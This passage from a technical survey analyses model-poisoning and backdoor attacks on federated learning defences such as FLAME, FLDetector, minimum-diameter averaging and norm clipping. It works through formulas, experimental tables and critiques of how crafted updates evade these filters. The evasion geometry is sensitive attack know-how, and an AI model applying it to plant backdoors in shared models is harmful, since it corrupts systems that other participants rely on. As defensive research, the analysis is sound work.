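Özfatura and colleagues find these parameters with a method from network pruning, the practice of removing weights that a neural network can do without. The method they use, FORCE, repeatedly removes weights that contribute little, taking account of how the remaining ones connect. It needs only a small amount of data, which malicious clients can supply. The attackers also always include biases and batch-normalisation parameters, which pruning methods usually leave alone because the model is sensitive to them. If $c_j$ is 1 for the selected parameters and 0 for the others, the malicious clients send

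$$u_j = \mu_j - \big(z_1(1-c_j)+z_2c_j\big)\sigma_j.$$

The first shift, $z_1$, is the small one from *A Little Is Enough*, about 0.25 with 25 clients and 5 attackers. The second is 1.5, a deviation that about 13% of normally distributed values would exceed in one direction or the other. It would be too large for Multi-Krum if the attackers used it everywhere. But suppose that the selected parameters make up 0.5% of the model and have average variance. The total displacement is then

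$$\sqrt{0.995\times0.25^2+0.005\times1.5^2}\,\sqrt\Sigma \approx 0.27\sqrt\Sigma,$$

compared with $0.25\sqrt\Sigma$ for the small shift alone and the estimated limit of $1.25\sqrt\Sigma$. Even if the selected parameters accounted for a fifth of the total variance, the displacement would be only $0.71\sqrt\Sigma$.

With identically distributed data, this attack reduced accuracy to 16% for Multi-Krum, 31% for Bulyan and 40% for trimmed mean. *A Little Is Enough* reduced Multi-Krum's accuracy only to 56%. With heterogeneous data, this attack reduced all three rules to about 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. These figures are for a version that limits how many of the selected weights can come from the network's final layer. Without that limit, pruning tends to select weights from this layer, which are large and vary more, so the attack is easier to detect.

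The improvement depends only partly on finding the right parameters. Random selections worked about as well when they covered a moderate share of the model, and did worse only when they were very small. In a separate test, attackers who used only their own gradients did at least as much damage as those who knew the benign updates.

A dynamic version, which keeps $z_2$ fixed and recalculates $z_1$ each round with a constraint like Min-Sum's, was stronger on average with identically distributed data but had a weakness with heterogeneous data, where the selected parameters often varied a lot between clients and used up most of the permitted distance, leaving little for the other parameters. Against the coordinate-wise median, the dynamic version reduced accuracy only to 49%, while Min-Max and Min-Sum both reduced it to 26%.

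*Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into an add-on for existing attacks. The attacker picks a small connected subnetwork, called a pill, from the important parameters of the current model. It then runs an existing attack, such as Min-Max, on the pill alone and inserts the result into an estimate of a benign update. Finally, it adjusts the size of the changes inside and outside the pill to make the whole update resemble a benign one. The attacker can move the pill during training to make it harder to trace.

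Guo and colleagues added this procedure to four attacks, including Min-Max and both of Fang and colleagues' methods, and tested them on three datasets with nine aggregators, among them Multi-Krum, Bulyan, median, trimmed mean and DnC. The modified attacks raised the model's error rate to more than twice its level under the original attacks on average, and to as much as seven times that level. These ratios don't give the absolute error rates, so a sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 2% to 14% or from 10% to 70%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the modified attacks get past almost all of the defences, including ones that had stopped the originals.

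The result challenges DnC in particular, because its random sampling is suited to detecting attacks that spread their changes evenly. If a pill had 1,000 parameters in a model of a million, a sample of 10,000 coordinates would include about ten of them. Ten shifts of 1.5 standard deviations give a combined displacement of $4.7\sigma$, which is below the $5.5\sigma$ that DnC's separation condition requires for 20% malicious clients.

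## Experiments on filters that use angle and history: FLAME and FLDetector

The filters in the previous section use one round at a time, and most of them measure distance. FLAME, a defence against backdoors, uses the direction of each update, and FLDetector compares each client's update with its earlier ones. Yang and colleagues attacked both with backdoors. They report that an untargeted attack based on Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's method failed completely against both, so the results below cover only backdoors.

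### How FLAME works

A backdoored update can point in an unusual direction, be unusually long, or closely resemble an honest update. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) has a separate step for each case.

The server first computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates, $1-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The distance is 0 for updates that point the same way and 1 for updates at right angles. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, then looks for a group containing more than half of the clients, and the server discards every update outside it. The group must contain a majority because, if the server split the updates into two clusters and dropped the smaller one, attackers could fill the smaller cluster with random models, and their backdoored models might end up with the honest ones.

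Next, the server clips the remaining updates to the median length of all $n$ updates, including those it has just discarded. As long as most clients are benign, the median cannot exceed the longest benign update, however long the malicious ones are. Finally, the server averages the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \lambda S, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}},$$

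where $S$ is the median length.

FLAME filters and clips updates first so that it needs to add less noise. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a model that detects intrusions in the network traffic of household devices, with 40 malicious clients among 100. Noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at $\sigma=0.1$, which reduced main-task accuracy to 54%. After filtering and clipping, $\sigma=0.01$ was enough, and main-task accuracy was 100%.

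FLAME also did well against published attacks. On CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, which trains the malicious model with a penalty for updates that look suspicious, reached 82% backdoor accuracy without a defence and 0% with FLAME. Main-task accuracy with FLAME was 91.9%, compared with 92.2% without an attack.

The formula for the noise comes from differential privacy, which limits how much one item of training data can change the probability of any result. The limit is a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently private model cannot contain a backdoor, though they prove this only for linear models. Their guarantee means little at usable noise levels. With $\delta=10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon=1$, $\lambda$ is about 4.8, so each parameter would receive noise nearly five times as large as the whole clipped update.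 Their CIFAR-10 model has about 2.7 million parameters, so the noise vector is as long as a clipped update when $\lambda$ is about 0.0006, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 8,000. A factor of $e^{8000}$ is too large to rule out a backdoor, so the case for the noise depends on experiments.

### Rotating a backdoor past the filter

Clipping shortens an update but does not turn it, so an attacker facing FLAME mainly has to worry about the angle. Yang and colleagues begin with the model-replacement update $g^p$, limit its length so that the server should not clip it, and rotate it towards the reference gradient $g^b$:

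$$g^u = g^p + \gamma(g^b-g^p), \qquad g^c = \frac{\lVert g^p\rVert}{\lVert g^u\rVert}\,g^u.$$

The second formula restores the original length. The attacker looks for the smallest $\gamma$ at which the largest cosine distance between $g^c$ and any benign update is no greater than the largest distance between any two benign updates.

A simple model shows how much of the backdoor can survive. Suppose that each benign update is the sum of a part that all clients share and an individual part, and that the individual parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between any two benign updates. The mean of many such updates points along the shared part, and its cosine with each of them is $\sqrt\rho$. Suppose also that the backdoor direction is at right angles to all of them. A crafted update of length 1, with a component $a$ along the mean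 and $\sqrt{1-a^2}$ along the backdoor, has cosine $a\sqrt\rho$ with every benign update. The constraint requires

$$a\sqrt\rho \ge \rho, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a\ge\sqrt\rho,$$

and the backdoor component can be as large as $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. That is 32% of the update's length when $\rho=0.9$, 71% when $\rho=0.5$ and 95% when $\rho=0.1$.

In this model, the crafted update has the same structure as an honest one, except that the backdoor replaces the individual part. When the server averages the updates, the honest individual parts largely cancel, but the backdoor does not, because all the malicious clients contribute the same one. Heterogeneity lowers $\rho$, which allows a larger backdoor.

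The constraint only approximates FLAME's acceptance rule. HDBSCAN may discard the benign updates that are furthest apart, and it could also discard a malicious update at the same distance. But each honest update it discards increases the weight of the malicious ones it keeps. If 5 of 100 clients are malicious, their updates have 5% of the weight in the average when the server accepts every update, and almost 10% when it accepts only 51, including all five of theirs.

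Yang and colleagues tested the attack on small convolutional networks over 200 training rounds. Half of the data on each malicious client carried the trigger. Their agnostic version replaces the angle constraint with the Euclidean one, so it needs no knowledge of FLAME. For comparison, they used the distributed backdoor attack, an earlier method that splits the trigger into four pieces and gives different pieces to different malicious clients. The table shows backdoor accuracy in per cent.

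| Data and malicious share | Distributed backdoor | Tailored, gradients known | Tailored, gradients unknown | Agnostic, gradients known | Agnostic, gradients unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2% | 3 | 65 | 53 | 60 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 13 | 75 | 74 | 74 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 27 | 79 | 80 | 79 | 63 |
| FEMNIST, 2% | 20 | 64 | 60 | 58 | 51 |
| FEMNIST, 5% | 19 | 89 | 82 | 82 | 74 |
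| FEMNIST, 20% | 43 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 86 |

Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 69% and 72% under the new attacks in the table, compared with 71% without an attack. On FEMNIST it was 90% to 92%, down from 94%.

On CIFAR-10, once 5% of the clients were malicious, an attacker who knew either the rule or the benign gradients did about as well as one who knew both. Only the attacker who knew neither did much worse. At 2%, seeing the benign gradients helped more. With two malicious clients out of 100, an attacker who can't see those gradients must estimate the largest distance between honest updates from a single pair. The estimate will usually be too low, which makes the attack more cautious than necessary.

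Yang and colleagues conclude that FLAME is much easier to attack when clients' data differ, but their results only partly support this. The tailored attack with known gradients did better on FEMNIST than on CIFAR-10 in most cases. However, on Fashion-MNIST, where the data were identically distributed, it reached 96% with 20% malicious clients, slightly more than on FEMNIST. The datasets also differ in difficulty and number of classes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of heterogeneity.

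### Did the attack face the whole defence?

The rise from 13% to 75% on CIFAR-10 overstates what optimisation adds, because the baseline is weak. The distributed backdoor attack is not designed to match the angles of honest updates, and Nguyen and colleagues had used it as an example of the large angular deviations their filter is meant to catch. They had already reduced its backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 3%. An attack that constrains its own training would be a better baseline. It would also help to know how model replacement performs without the rotation, since some of the gain may come from starting with a stronger attack.

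Yang and colleagues describe FLAME in two different ways. In their text, it clips first, then clusters and averages, with no noise. In their pseudocode, it clusters first, then clips and adds noise, as in the original. The order makes no difference if the server measures angles between updates, since clipping leaves those angles unchanged. It could matter if the server measures angles between the clients' whole models, as in Nguyen and colleagues' formula for cosine distance. Leaving out the noise could change the result completely, and the experimental settings that Yang and colleagues list do not include a noise level.

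Nguyen and colleagues had themselves shown that the defence can depend heavily on the steps after filtering. In a test with 80 malicious clients among 200, each malicious client poisoned a random share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that there would be no clear gap between the backdoored models and the honest ones. The filter rejected only honest models, and about two thirds of those it accepted were malicious. Backdoor accuracy was 100% with filtering alone but 0% with the full defence, even though the full defence still accepted mostly malicious models. They argue that bringing the malicious updates closer to the honest ones weakened the backdoor enough for the noise to remove it.

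If Yang and colleagues ran FLAME without noise, their experiments mainly confirm the known result that attackers can get past the filter. If they included the noise, their attack keeps enough of the backdoor to survive it, which would be a more serious problem for FLAME. The second possibility is plausible because searching for the boundary is a much more precise way to approach the honest updates than varying the amount of poisoned data. A run with the original noise formula, with backdoor accuracy recorded after each of the three steps, would show whether the attack survives the noise.

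No one appears to have independently replicated the rotation attack, and FLAME's developers do not appear to have published a reply. Researchers continue to build on the defence, and Yordanov (2025), in a thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, still describes FLAME as state of the art.

### FLDetector: predicting what a client will send

FLAME treats each round separately, so a client that it discards in one round starts the next with a clean record. *FLDetector* (2022) presents a method that judges clients over several rounds. It relies on the fact that an honest client's gradient changes in a fairly predictable way as the model moves. If $g_i^{t-1}$ is the client's previous update, the server predicts

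$$\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H^t(w_t-w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the current model and $\hat H^t$ is an estimate of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. In a model with one parameter, for example, if the last gradient was 2, the estimated curvature is 3 and the parameter has moved by −0.1, the prediction is 1.7.

The server measures the distance $e_i^t$ between the prediction and the update that arrives. It divides this by the sum of all clients' errors in the round and averages the result over the last $N$ rounds:

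$$s_i^t = \frac1N\sum_{r=0}^{N-1}\frac{e_i^{t-r}}{\sum_k e_k^{t-r}}.$$

If all 50 clients are equally predictable, each has a score of 0.02. The server then uses a statistical test to check whether the scores form more than one cluster. If they do, it splits the scores into two clusters and treats the clients in the higher-scoring one as malicious.

FLDetector should tolerate some of the differences between clients' data that cause errors in distance-based filters. It predicts each client's update starting from that client's last one, so a client whose gradients are consistently skewed in one direction remains predictable. Sampling noise is more of a problem because the prediction error includes fresh noise from two rounds. The server also uses the same Hessian estimate for every client, although the curvature of the loss may differ between clients with different data.

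Yang and colleagues did not build an attack tailored to FLDetector, because its use of past rounds is difficult to include in the optimisation. (They say that no tailored attack on it exists, but *FLDetector* had already reported tests with attacks adapted to the method.) They used the agnostic attack with gradients unknown, which keeps each crafted update about as close to the benign updates as those are to one another. This also limits its prediction error. If $c_t$ is the largest distance allowed in round $t$ and $e_c^t$ is the crafted update's error, then for any benign client $j$,

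$$e_c^t \le e_j^t + c_t + c_{t-1}.$$

This follows from the triangle inequality. The crafted update is at most $c_t$ from client $j$'s update, which is $e_j^t$ from the prediction for client $j$. The distance between the predictions for client $j$ and the malicious client equals the distance between their previous updates, because the Hessian term is the same in both predictions and cancels. This distance is at most $c_{t-1}$.

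The bound alone does not guarantee that the attack goes unnoticed. If honest updates differ only through independent sampling noise, $c_t$ is about as large as an honest prediction error, so the crafted update's error could be three times the honest one. The crafted update's error should usually be much smaller, because averaging reduces the noise in the reference gradient and the backdoor part should change slowly as long as the attacker keeps aiming at a similar backdoored model. With a constant backdoor part and a reference averaged over five clients, the malicious prediction error would be at most about 45% of an honest client's. FLDetector would not flag an update for being too predictable, since it flags only the higher scores.

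In Yang and colleagues' plots of the scores, the five malicious clients look much like the honest ones throughout training, so clustering has nothing to separate. Backdoor accuracy, again in per cent, was high in most cases:

| Data | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 86 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 72 | 84 | 89 |
| FEMNIST | 48 | 63 | 73 | 90 |

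Main-task accuracy barely changed on the first two datasets. On FEMNIST it fell from 96% to 90%, a drop that an operator might notice.

The experiment did not include an ordinary backdoor attack on FLDetector, so it cannot show how much of the success was due to optimisation. There is some reason to think a cruder attack would also have worked. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector failed to identify malicious clients accurately in many of its tests, and attributes this to differences between clients' data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) criticises detection methods more generally for flagging benign clients, especially when untargeted and targeted attacks occur together. Both papers propose competing methods, so their authors had an interest in finding weaknesses, but the papers add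 to the doubts about FLDetector and come from outside the group that designed the optimised attack.

Yang and colleagues' pseudocode also leaves out part of the original defence. *FLDetector* removes the clients it flags and restarts training without them, whereas the pseudocode only excludes them from the current round. The omission would matter only if the scores separated, but even a brief separation could matter a great deal, because the original defence would then remove the attackers for good and discard the model they had helped to train.

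## Experiments on minimum-diameter selection

Worker momentum, like FLDetector, makes use of past updates. Of the six aggregators that Farhadkhani and colleagues analysed with momentum in 2022, minimum-diameter averaging, or MDA, has the best guarantee. It judges updates as a group instead of scoring them one at a time. The server considers every possible group of $n-f$ updates and measures each group's diameter, the distance between its two members that are furthest apart. It then averages the group with the smallest diameter:

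$$S^* \in \arg\min_{|S|=n-f}\ \max_{i,j\in S}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{MDA}(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S^*}u_i.$$

Farhadkhani and colleagues trace the rule to statistician Peter Rousseeuw's 1985 paper on robust estimation. El Mhamdi and colleagues used it in distributed learning in 2018.

The number of groups grows from 53,130 with 25 clients and 5 attackers to about 10 billion with 50 clients and 10 attackers, and the server has to repeat the search every round. Farhadkhani and colleagues left MDA out of their experiments whenever the computation became too large.

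The server can find the group with the smallest diameter without listing every group. It guesses a diameter and looks for two updates that are further apart than the guess. At least one of them has to go, so the server tries each removal as a separate branch and continues each branch until no such pair remains or it has removed $f$ updates. For $f=10$ this takes at most 1,024 branches per guess, and about 11 guesses are enough to find the smallest diameter among 50 clients. In the worst case, the work still doubles with each additional attacker, so the method would not help with 200 attackers among 1,000 clients.

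### The error bound

Let $\Delta$ be the diameter of the honest updates. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, for $f<n/2$, the output of MDA lies within

$$\frac{2f}{n-f}\,\Delta$$

of the honest mean, whatever the attackers send. They also show that no deterministic aggregator can guarantee less than half of this. The table gives both limits as multiples of $\Delta$.

| Malicious share | Best possible guarantee, $f/(n-f)$ | MDA, $2f/(n-f)$ |
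|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.86 |

The proof compares the selected group with the honest one. Both have $n-f$ members and they differ in at most $f$ of them, so swapping at most $f$ updates turns the honest group into the selected one. The groups also share at least $n-2f > 0$ members. Every honest update is within $\Delta$ of any shared member, and so is every selected update, because the selected group's diameter cannot exceed $\Delta$. Each swap therefore replaces an update with one at most $2\Delta$ away. Summing over at most $f$ swaps and dividing by $n-f$ gives the bound.

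An attacker can get arbitrarily close to this bound. In the earlier MultiKrum example, ten honest clients sent −1, thirty sent 0 and ten attackers sent a value just below +1. The honest diameter is 1, so the bound is 0.5. MDA also drops the −1s, and its output is almost 0.5 away from the honest mean.

When noise is independent across many coordinates, two honest updates are about $\sqrt2$ times as far from each other as each is from the mean. Multiplying 0.5 by $\sqrt2$ gives 0.71, the constant for MDA in the variance-to-norm condition that Guerraoui and colleagues use.

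### How malicious updates displace honest ones

The server never checks whether its group is the honest one, only whether another group is tighter. Suppose that all $f$ attackers send the same vector $x$. The copies are at distance zero from one another, so they take up $f$ places in the group without adding to its diameter. Leaving exact ties aside, MDA selects them if and only if there are $n-2f$ honest updates that all lie

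- less than $\Delta$ from one another, and
- less than $\Delta$ from $x$.

These honest updates and the $f$ copies then form a group of $n-f$ with a diameter below $\Delta$, so the aggregator selects it over the fully honest group. The converse holds because replacing an honest member with another copy of $x$ never makes a group wider. If the best group contains one copy, a group containing all $f$ copies is therefore at least as good. The aggregator thus accepts either all of the attackers' updates or none, and when it accepts them, it discards $f$ honest updates.

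For example, five honest clients send 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10, with a mean of 5 and a diameter of 10. Two attackers send the same value:

| Malicious value | Group that MDA selects | Diameter | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5, 6, 10, 10, 10 | 5 | 8.2 |
| 14.9 | 5, 6, 10, 14.9, 14.9 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| 15.1 | 0, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 10 | 5 |

At 14.9 the output is larger than any honest value. At 15.1 the attack has no effect at all.

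Yang and colleagues search for this boundary with their general method, moving a model-replacement update towards the average benign momentum. The tailored attack stops when the crafted vector is within $\Delta$ of $n-2f$ benign momentums. The agnostic attack stops only when the vector is within $\Delta$ of all of them, including those it would displace. In the example, the agnostic attack would have to stop at 10, while the tailored one could stop just below 15.

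The agnostic constraint is stricter than MDA requires. If $x$ is within $\Delta$ of every honest update, two attackers are normally enough to get it accepted. This is because the server can form a tighter group than the honest one by dropping the honest update furthest from $x$ and one of the two honest updates that are furthest apart.

When noise is independent across many coordinates, the two constraints allow about the same displacement. If $\Sigma$ is again the honest spread, honest updates are about $\sqrt{2\Sigma}$ apart, and a vector displaced from their mean by $r$ is about $\sqrt{\Sigma+r^2}$ from each of them, so it passes if $r$ is at most about $\sqrt\Sigma$. If 20% of clients are malicious, their copies of this vector make up a quarter of the selected group and move its average by about $0.25\sqrt\Sigma$, which is around a third of the worst case.

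### Backdoor results

Yang and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on MDA with a momentum coefficient of $\beta=0.9$, using the same small networks and 200 training rounds as for FLAME. The table shows backdoor accuracy (%) for the distributed backdoor attack and for their tailored attack with known gradients.

| Data and attack | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
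| Fashion-MNIST, distributed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, tailored | 1 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, distributed | 3 | 3 | 5 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10, tailored | 14 | 67 | 81 | 92 |
| FEMNIST, distributed | 24 | 43 | 68 | 76 |
| FEMNIST, tailored | 30 | 83 | 89 | 96 |

The tailored attack changed main-task accuracy by at most one percentage point. Optimisation added much less on FEMNIST than on the other two datasets, because the simpler attack already did well there.

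The distributed backdoor is a weak baseline, as it was for FLAME. Yang and colleagues also tried the attack from *Attack of the Tails*, which is a fairer comparison. With 20% malicious clients, that attack reached backdoor accuracies of 0% on Fashion-MNIST, 1% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on FEMNIST. Their own attack reached 45%, 80% and 78%, even when the attacker knew neither the aggregator nor the benign gradients. Searching for the acceptance boundary has a clearer advantage against MDA than against FLAME.

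The jump from 1% to 99% on Fashion-MNIST more likely comes from the malicious updates' growing weight in the average than from the server starting to accept them. Yang and colleagues used 50 clients, so a 5% share means two or three attackers. Given the geometry, that should already be enough for acceptance if the attackers know the honest momentums. The server therefore probably accepted the updates at every share, but their effect was too small at 10%. If all of them get through, the malicious updates make up 11% of the average when 10% of clients are malicious, and 25% when 20% are.

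Backdoor accuracy can also make a gradual change look sudden. The model's prediction for a triggered image changes only when the attacker's class outscores the correct one. If most test images are about equally far from that point, their predictions change at about the same time. This explanation fits the agnostic attack, whose stricter constraint reduced backdoor accuracy from 99% to 61% at a 20% share on Fashion-MNIST with gradients known.

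The threshold does not appear to be the same across datasets, since 10% malicious clients were enough for 67% backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack's success seems to depend on the share of malicious clients rather than their number. With 20% malicious clients, the tailored attack reached 83%, 84% and 81% on CIFAR-10 for 30, 40 and 50 clients. Yang and colleagues don't report how often MDA selected the malicious momentums, which would show directly whether attacks at low shares were limited because MDA rejected the momentums or because the momentums were too weak.

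### What momentum changed

If honest updates differ only through sampling noise, momentum with $\beta=0.99$ should reduce their spread about fourteenfold. The permitted displacement should shrink just as much. Yang and colleagues repeated their tests with other values of $\beta$, and the results for the tailored attack with gradients known show nothing so dramatic:

| | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=0.6$ | $\beta=0.9$ | $\beta=0.99$ |
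|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise remaining, in theory | 100 | 50 | 23 | 7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% malicious | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20% malicious | 95 | 89 | 99 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% malicious | 76 | 69 | 67 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% malicious | 91 | 85 | 81 | 71 |
| FEMNIST, 10% malicious | 83 | 76 | 83 | 84 |
| FEMNIST, 20% malicious | 95 | 91 | 89 | 92 |

(All figures are percentages, and all rows but the first give backdoor accuracy.)

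Momentum helped on CIFAR-10, where backdoor accuracy fell steadily as $\beta$ rose, but the attack still worked on most triggered images. On FEMNIST, momentum made almost no difference, as the theory predicts for heterogeneous data.

The results on Fashion-MNIST are harder to explain, because the data there were identically distributed. Without momentum, 10% malicious clients achieved nothing, while 20% with $\beta=0.99$ reached a backdoor accuracy of 71%. Doubling the malicious share makes the malicious part of the average 2.25 times as large, but a fourteenfold smaller displacement should still have left the attack about six times weaker. If the estimate of the permitted displacement is roughly right, the honest spread cannot have shrunk by anywhere near a factor of fourteen.

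One possible reason is that each client keeps the same data throughout training. Yang and colleagues define a client's gradient as the gradient on all of its local data, and they list no batch size among their settings. If clients used all their data every round, there was no sampling noise for momentum to remove. Two clients with random samples from the same source would still disagree a little, in much the same way each round.

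Small batches would only partly restore the benefit. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 1,000 for each of 50 clients. If a client draws batches of 50, the variance of its gradient around its own full-data gradient is about 20 times the variance due to its limited sample of 1,000 images. Momentum with $\beta=0.99$ reduces the batch variance to 0.5% of its original value but doesn't reduce the variance due to the limited sample. With the initial batch variance set to 1, the total variance falls from 1.05 to 0.055, so the standard deviation falls to about 23% of its original value instead of 7%. Identically distributed data therefore do not guarantee the full reduction, which also requires fresh samples from the common distribution every round.

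### The case for momentum

The analysis by Farhadkhani and colleagues makes exactly that assumption. All honest clients draw their gradients from the same distribution, with unbiased noise of variance at most $\sigma^2$. Under a smooth loss, they prove that the expected squared gradient after $T$ rounds with MDA is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\cdot\frac{1+4f^2}{n-f}}.$$

This bound goes to zero for any $f<n/2$, so an untargeted attacker cannot permanently keep the model away from a point where the gradient is zero. The guarantee may take many rounds to become useful, however. With five attackers, $1+4f^2$ is 101, so, ignoring constants, the bound requires about a hundred times as many rounds as with the same honest clients and no attackers. The theorem also ties momentum to the learning rate $\eta$ through $\beta=\sqrt{1-24\eta L}$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient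 can change. A higher $\beta$ therefore goes with a lower learning rate, but both groups of researchers kept the learning rate fixed while varying $\beta$.

Farhadkhani and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than the bound. MDA was among the aggregators that recovered with $\beta=0.99$ in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, which had 5 attackers among 25 clients. The recovery also occurred on MNIST with 5 attackers among 15 clients and 800 rounds of training. Without momentum, *A Little Is Enough* in particular could do serious damage. When 7 of the 15 clients on MNIST were malicious, good results required $\beta=0.999$ and more rounds.

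These tests used attacks of fixed strength. In the reversed-mean attack, malicious clients sent $-0.1$ times the estimated honest gradient. Even if MDA selected all five malicious clients and 15 of the honest ones on CIFAR-10, its output would be about 73% of the honest mean, which would slow training but not reverse it. In the *A Little Is Enough* attack, malicious clients shifted every coordinate by one standard deviation. In the other two attacks, which were cruder, they reversed the sign of their own gradients or trained on wrong labels.

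Farhadkhani and colleagues describe the first two attacks in terms of gradients, not momentums. If they computed the standard deviation from raw gradients, a shift of one standard deviation would equal about 14 standard deviations of the momentums with $\beta=0.99$, and MDA would easily exclude it. A competent attacker would measure the spread of the momentums and reduce the shift to match. The experiments show that momentum stops attacks that don't adapt to it, but they don't show that it stops the best attack.

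The two sets of results are compatible. Farhadkhani and colleagues measured damage to the main task, which was also fine in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where CIFAR-10 accuracy was 71% to 73% under the tailored attack at every value of $\beta$. Yang and colleagues also report that the untargeted attack that failed against FLAME and FLDetector failed against MDA with momentum. An untargeted attacker has to overcome the honest gradient, which opposes the attack in every round. A backdoor meets much less resistance because the honest clients' data do not contain the trigger.

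The evidence that momentum helps MDA resist untargeted attacks is therefore fairly good but incomplete. Yang and colleagues give no figures for the untargeted attack that failed, and Farhadkhani and colleagues did not search for the largest displacement MDA would accept.

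## Experiments on norm clipping and centred clipping

Unlike minimum-diameter averaging, clipping does not filter out any updates, so malicious updates always have some influence. Untargeted attacks failed against the three filters that Yang and colleagues tested, but did severe damage when the server relied on clipping.

Clipping remains attractive to operators of production systems, partly because it takes little computation. Krum compares every pair of updates, so its computation grows with the square of the number of clients, while a server that clips can process each update separately. Karimireddy and colleagues add that a single round of clipping is compatible with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

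### What a limit on length leaves open

Norm clipping shortens every update longer than $\tau$ to length $\tau$ and then averages. If clients 1 to $f$ are malicious, the triangle inequality limits their part of the average:

$$\left\lVert \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{f}\mathrm{clip}_\tau(u_i)\right\rVert \le \frac{f\tau}{n}.$$

The attackers reach this limit by all sending the same vector, of length at least $\tau$. If 5 of 50 clients are attackers and $\tau=10$, they can add a vector of length 1 to the average in every round. With a learning rate of 1, they can move the model a distance of 200 by pushing in the same direction for 200 rounds.

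The limit says nothing about direction, so the attackers can push exactly against the honest mean. Suppose that this mean has length $\mu$ and that no honest update is long enough for the server to clip it. The average then points backwards when

$$f\tau > (n-f)\mu, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tau > \frac{n-f}{f}\,\mu.$$

This happens when the threshold is more than 9 times the length of the honest mean if 10% of clients are malicious, or more than 4 times if 20% are. The honest mean is usually much shorter than a single honest update, because noise and heterogeneity make the updates partly cancel. A threshold that lets most honest updates through can therefore easily be too high, especially late in training, when the honest mean has shrunk.

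Lowering $\tau$ helps only until the server is clipping every honest update. Let $\rho$ again be the cosine of the angle between any two honest updates. Once all of them have length $\tau$, each contributes $\tau\sqrt\rho$ along their shared direction, and the attackers reverse the average if

$$\sqrt\rho < \frac{f}{n-f}.$$

This condition does not depend on the threshold, because lowering the threshold further shortens the honest and malicious contributions equally, just as reducing the learning rate would. With 20% malicious clients, the honest updates need an average cosine of at least about 0.06 to keep the model moving forwards.

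### A reversed sign vector within the threshold

Yang and colleagues start from a benign gradient $g^b$, which can be a random choice, and move against its signs:

$$g^c = g^b - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(g^b), \qquad \text{with the largest } \gamma \text{ such that } \lVert g^c\rVert\le\tau.$$

When $\tau$ is much larger than $\lVert g^b\rVert$, nearly all of the crafted update's length comes from the sign vector, and each of the $d$ parameters receives a push of about $\tau/\sqrt d$. In a model with a million parameters and $\tau=10$, this push is only 0.01 per parameter, always opposite to the direction $g^b$ indicates.

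The tests used 50 clients, all of which took part in all 200 rounds. With $\tau=10$ and 10% malicious clients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66% to 11%, about the level of random guessing. It fell to 14% when the attacker had to estimate the benign gradients from its own data. In the same setting, *A Little Is Enough* left accuracy at 49%, and the attack of Fang and colleagues left it at 65%.

The attack by Fang and colleagues, as Yang and colleagues implemented it, also moves against the signs of a benign gradient, but differs mainly in how far it moves. It repeatedly halves $\gamma$, which makes sense against Krum. An attacker facing norm clipping has no need to reduce $\gamma$, because the server never rejects a long update.

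Yang and colleagues call the defence in their experiments centred clipping, but their formula limits each update's distance from zero, and so does the constraint in their attack. Their results are therefore best read as a test of plain norm clipping.

### When a longer update does more harm

Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who guessed the threshold incorrectly. The table shows accuracy (%) when 20% of clients were malicious and knew the benign gradients. In the last column, the attackers made their updates ten times as long as the threshold. The FEMNIST runs also used bucketing, which averages small groups of updates before clipping.

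| Data and threshold | No attack | Length kept to $\tau$ | Length of $10\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, $\tau=0.1$ | 81 | 79 | 77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, $\tau=1$ | 84 | 73 | 75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, $\tau=10$ | 84 | 40 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, $\tau=0.1$ | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, $\tau=1$ | 40 | 32 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, $\tau=10$ | 66 | 11 | 9 |
| FEMNIST, $\tau=0.1$ | 87 | 86 | 77 |
| FEMNIST, $\tau=1$ | 94 | 85 | 11 |
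| FEMNIST, $\tau=10$ | 92 | 9 | 7 |

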